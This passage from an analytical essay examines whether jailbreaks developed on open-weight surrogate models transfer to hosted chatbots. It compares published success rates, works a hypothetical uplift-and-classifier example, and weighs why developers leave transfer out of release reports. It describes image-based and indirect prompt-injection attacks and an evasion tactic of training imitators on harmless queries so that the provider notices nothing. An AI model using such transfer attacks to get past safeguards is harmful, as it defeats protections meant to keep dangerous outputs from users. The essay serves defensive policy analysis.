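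*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested attacks hidden in images, again starting from Qwen2-VL-7B. GPT-5 answered 24% of the requests without the attack and 26% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 30% without the attack and 20% with it. All the percentages are even, which suggests a set of about 50 requests, so the increase for GPT-5 could be a single answer.

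The table puts the results side by side. The studies used different requests and different definitions of success, so only large differences mean anything.

| Study | Attacks developed on | Hosted target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5-14B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.8% |
| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4.1 | 29.5% |
| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% |
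| *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* | Qwen2-VL-7B | GPT-5 | 26% (24% with no attack) |
| *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* | Qwen2-VL-7B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% (30% with no attack) |
| *TAO-Attack* | Vicuna-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% |
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | Qwen3 VL 235B | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |
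| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | Qwen3 VL 235B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears three times, with rates of 20.8%, 20% and 1%. The 20% is from an image attack that failed, since the model answered more of the requests without the attack. The 20.8% could be much more serious, but judging that requires knowing how many of the same requests succeeded before the researchers improved them. Angell and colleagues also found that weak judges often count a response as a successful jailbreak when the model neither refused nor said anything harmful, so studies that use such judges overstate transfer.

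Other results suggest that transfer is still a threat. In one experiment described earlier, most of the strongest attacks on gpt-oss-120b also worked on GPT-5. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) reports that an attacking model learned more widely applicable strategies when it trained against gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B, two open-weight models with strong safety training. The attacking model adapts to its target's replies, so this result isn't pure transfer.

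The experiments may also understate what the newest releases make possible. The image researchers attribute their poor results partly to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 being at least ten times larger than their surrogate, and they couldn't afford to try a bigger one. Meta and Mistral have since published the weights of far larger models. A well-funded attacker could use these models, which are probably too expensive for most academic teams.

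Outside researchers have a harder time judging how much classifiers help, because when a request fails, they often can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked it. Only the developer hosting the model can tell for certain.

The biggest problem with using weak transfer to explain the silence is that weak transfer would be good news for developers. OpenAI and Meta both published reassuring results about biology and cybersecurity to justify releasing weights. If they had tested attacks from their open-weight models on their hosted ones and found that 1% worked, they could have added a sentence saying so. Their silence suggests that they either assumed transfer was weak without testing it or had some other reason for leaving it out.

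### A worked example

Suppose a company runs a hosted model, and researchers send it 1,000 forbidden requests using the best attacks they can develop on existing open-weight models. The model answers 40 of them. These numbers are invented. The researchers then add one new open-weight model to the set they use to develop attacks, and repeat the test.

Suppose 40 of 1,000 attacks on a hosted model succeed before a new model is released. If the new model is unrelated to the hosted one and the successes rise to 46, the surrogate uplift, or increase in the success rate, is 0.6 percentage points. If it is a close relative and the successes rise to 160, the uplift is 12 points. A classifier that stops 90% of the successful attacks would leave 4 successes before the release, 4.6 with the unrelated model and 16 with the close relative.

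| Surrogates available | Successes per 1,000 requests | Uplift | Successes after the classifier | Uplift after the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing models only | 40 | – | 4 | – |
| Existing models and an unrelated new one | 46 | 0.6 points | 4.6 | 0.06 points |
| Existing models and a close relative | 160 | 12 points | 16 | 1.2 points |

For the unrelated model, the developer can reasonably say that attackers already had enough surrogates, with or without the classifier. That argument doesn't hold for the relative, because it makes attacks four times as successful. The classifier cuts the relative's uplift from 12 points to 1.2, but that is still twice the unrelated model's uplift with no classifier, and attackers still get four times as many answers as they did before the relative's release.

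Sixteen answers per 1,000 may be tolerable if the requests are for insults, but not if they are for instructions that would help someone make a weapon. For a long project, the risk would also depend on whether the same jailbreak kept working and whether the company noticed.

The example also assumes that the classifier stops new attacks as reliably as old ones. If it stopped 90% of the original 40 successes but only half of the 120 that the relative added, 64 would still succeed and the uplift would be 6 points. This could happen if attackers had practised on a published filter similar to the private one.

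To find out whether a new model helps attackers jailbreak a hosted model, a developer would have to compare attacks made with and without it before publishing the weights. Both sets of attacks need the same total number of attempts, because more attempts produce more successes even if the new model is useless. The developer would also have to record how many requests the hosted model answers with no attack, use a strict judge, and count successes with the product's safeguards both on and off.

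A small uplift takes many requests to measure. With 1,000 separate requests for each set of surrogates, the difference between 4% and 4.6% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so chance could easily produce it. The developer would need roughly 9,000 requests per set for the difference to be twice its standard error. An uplift of 12 points would be clear with a few hundred. A test of that size could catch the cases that matter most, even if it couldn't show that the uplift from an unrelated model was exactly zero.

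A developer can test jailbreak transfer to its own hosted models with safeguards on and off. To test another company's model, it would have to use the public API, where that company might close its account, or ask the company to run the test. It couldn't switch off the other company's safeguards, so only that company could produce both sets of figures.

### Other companies bear the cost

A company that publishes weights gets publicity, users and outside improvements to its model. If somebody uses the weights to jailbreak a rival's chatbot, the rival has to deal with the consequences. The publisher therefore has little reason to look for the problem and even less to write about it.

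This explanation fits Meta's Llama years, when the company had no leading closed language model to protect and cited jailbreaks of its rivals' APIs in defence of open weights. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI doesn't discuss transfer from gpt-oss, or Meta transfer from Muse Glimmer, because each company was selling access to a hosted model that its own release might have made easier to jailbreak.

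Google also has both an open model, Gemma, and a closed one, Gemini. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) states that Gemma 4 "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models". But tests of Gemma's own behaviour wouldn't show whether it helps people attack Gemini.

Some companies that publish weights also offer hosted models. Researchers who paired the two kinds of model found examples at Alibaba and at Z.ai, which had both a public GLM-4V-9B and a hosted GLM-4V-Plus. A Chinese developer that publishes weights can therefore expose its own products to transferred jailbreaks, although its American rivals may have more to lose.

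If jailbreak transfer did rivals much harm, one would expect them to complain, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI didn't blame open weights in their press statements of July 2023. Transfer may have done them little harm compared with jailbreaks that need no surrogate model.

### Defence as the hosted developer's job

Developers may leave transfer out because they think whoever runs a hosted model should make it safe. A developer could care a great deal about attacks on rivals' models and still believe that only the companies running those models can do anything useful about them.

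There is a good practical case for leaving transfer out, because the developer of a hosted model has to defend against handmade jailbreaks and automated attacks that need only query access, and the same defences work against transferred attacks. The developer also has tools that the publisher of an open-weight model lacks. Casper and colleagues note that developers of leading closed models often combine safety training, content classifiers and enforcement of their usage policies, and that none of these gives reliable protection once anyone can download the weights. Angell and colleagues conclude from their transfer results that safety depends on safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers, which a company can inspect and upgrade separately.

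Open-weight models might help with this defence. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) examines whether a company could screen requests with small models, because jailbreaks often carry over from large models to small ones. In one example, a jailbreak generated on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters also worked on a model with 125 million. If a request makes the small model misbehave, the company could flag it before the large model answers.

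Similarly, Chang and colleagues report that Mistral and Meta often publish open-weight models with relatively light built-in safety and leave the defences to whoever deploys them. They quote Meta as telling developers who build on Llama 3.3 that they are "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case."

But a business that builds on Llama has chosen the model and can read about its limits. A company whose hosted model is attacked with Llama's help made no such choice, and it may not know which surrogate the attackers used or when a better one is about to appear. The publisher knows both before anyone else. Even if the company should do most of the work of defending its model, the publisher could warn it or let it test the weights early, as OpenAI suggested in 2024 for companies that run critical infrastructure.

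The hosted developer's defences also have a gap that it can't easily close. Angell and colleagues trained imitators using only harmless questions, to simulate an attacker who wants to avoid sending suspicious requests to a company's API. A company that looks for harmful prompts might see nothing unusual until it received the finished jailbreak.

### Malicious fine-tuning takes the attention

Someone who has trained away an open-weight model's refusals doesn't need to attack another company's product, worry about having an account closed, or find a new jailbreak when the old one stops working. A developer with limited time would reasonably test the danger from this kind of training first, and might never test jailbreak transfer.

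Research on open-weight safety has similar priorities. Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in five groups, three of which concern resistance to harmful fine-tuning and other tampering. They note that open and closed models can both be vulnerable to jailbreaks, and treat tampering as the additional danger of open weights. They also consider only safeguards with "distinct implications" for open-weight models, which excludes general tools such as content filters. This focus makes jailbreak transfer to closed models easy to miss.

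Estimates of the harm also draw attention to the open model's own abilities. The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Its author guesses that publishing the weights of such models would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, mostly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic, and stresses that the number is very uncertain. The essay also considers the benefits for safety research, the effect on public awareness and the risk of revealing new training methods to competitors. It doesn't discuss attacks on hosted models, although the 100,000 figure is relative to closed models with high-quality safeguards.

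Jailbreaks that transfer from an open model could weaken a hosted model's safeguards. The danger from transfer depends on what the hosted model can do, unlike the danger from fine-tuning, which depends on what the open model can do.

The fine-tuning explanation is limited because closed models are still ahead of open-weight ones. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the gap is only 6 to 12 months. During that time, a hosted model can do things that no open-weight model can, and a transferred jailbreak may be the easiest way to get at them. Once an open-weight model has the same abilities, attackers can use it instead, and transfer matters much less. A developer that publishes a model well behind the frontier and tests only fine-tuning may therefore be testing the smaller of the two dangers.

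Other priorities also better explain why a developer didn't test for transfer than why it didn't mention transfer at all. Running existing jailbreaks on two models would take far less work than a fine-tuning study like OpenAI's. A developer that had considered transfer but given it lower priority could have said so in a sentence.

### Companies may have considered it privately

Some developers may have tested transfer and not published the results. Publishing a high success rate would show attackers where to start, and might embarrass a company that released the model anyway.

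Labs have the means to test transfer before a release. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the organisers of the competition it describes gave each participating lab the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight models. A lab could rerun the open-weight attacks on an unreleased hosted model in an afternoon and never mention it. These attacks are prompt injections, but a lab that has them would probably think of running the same test with jailbreaks.

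The organisers also seem to have considered transfer when deciding what to publish. They released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but not on any closed model, and they offer to run tests with the full set on request. They don't say they chose the 95 for their failure to transfer, but it's hard to see another reason. Transfer probably did shape this release decision, although the decision concerned attack texts and not a model.

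Private testing is a weak explanation without further evidence, because it would explain why any document leaves transfer out, even one from a company that never thought about it. Secrecy about the attacks can't be the whole reason either, because companies regularly publish success rates without the prompts. OpenAI did this for the attacks it carried over from its older models to Astra.

If a company privately found little transfer, it could have reassured people by publishing the number. If it found a lot, it either released the weights anyway or changed its plans, and a change would probably show up as an unexplained delay or a smaller model than expected. Such delays have happened, but each has several other possible causes. Some reviewers sign nondisclosure agreements, as METR did for gpt-oss, so even people who know of such a test might be unable to say so.
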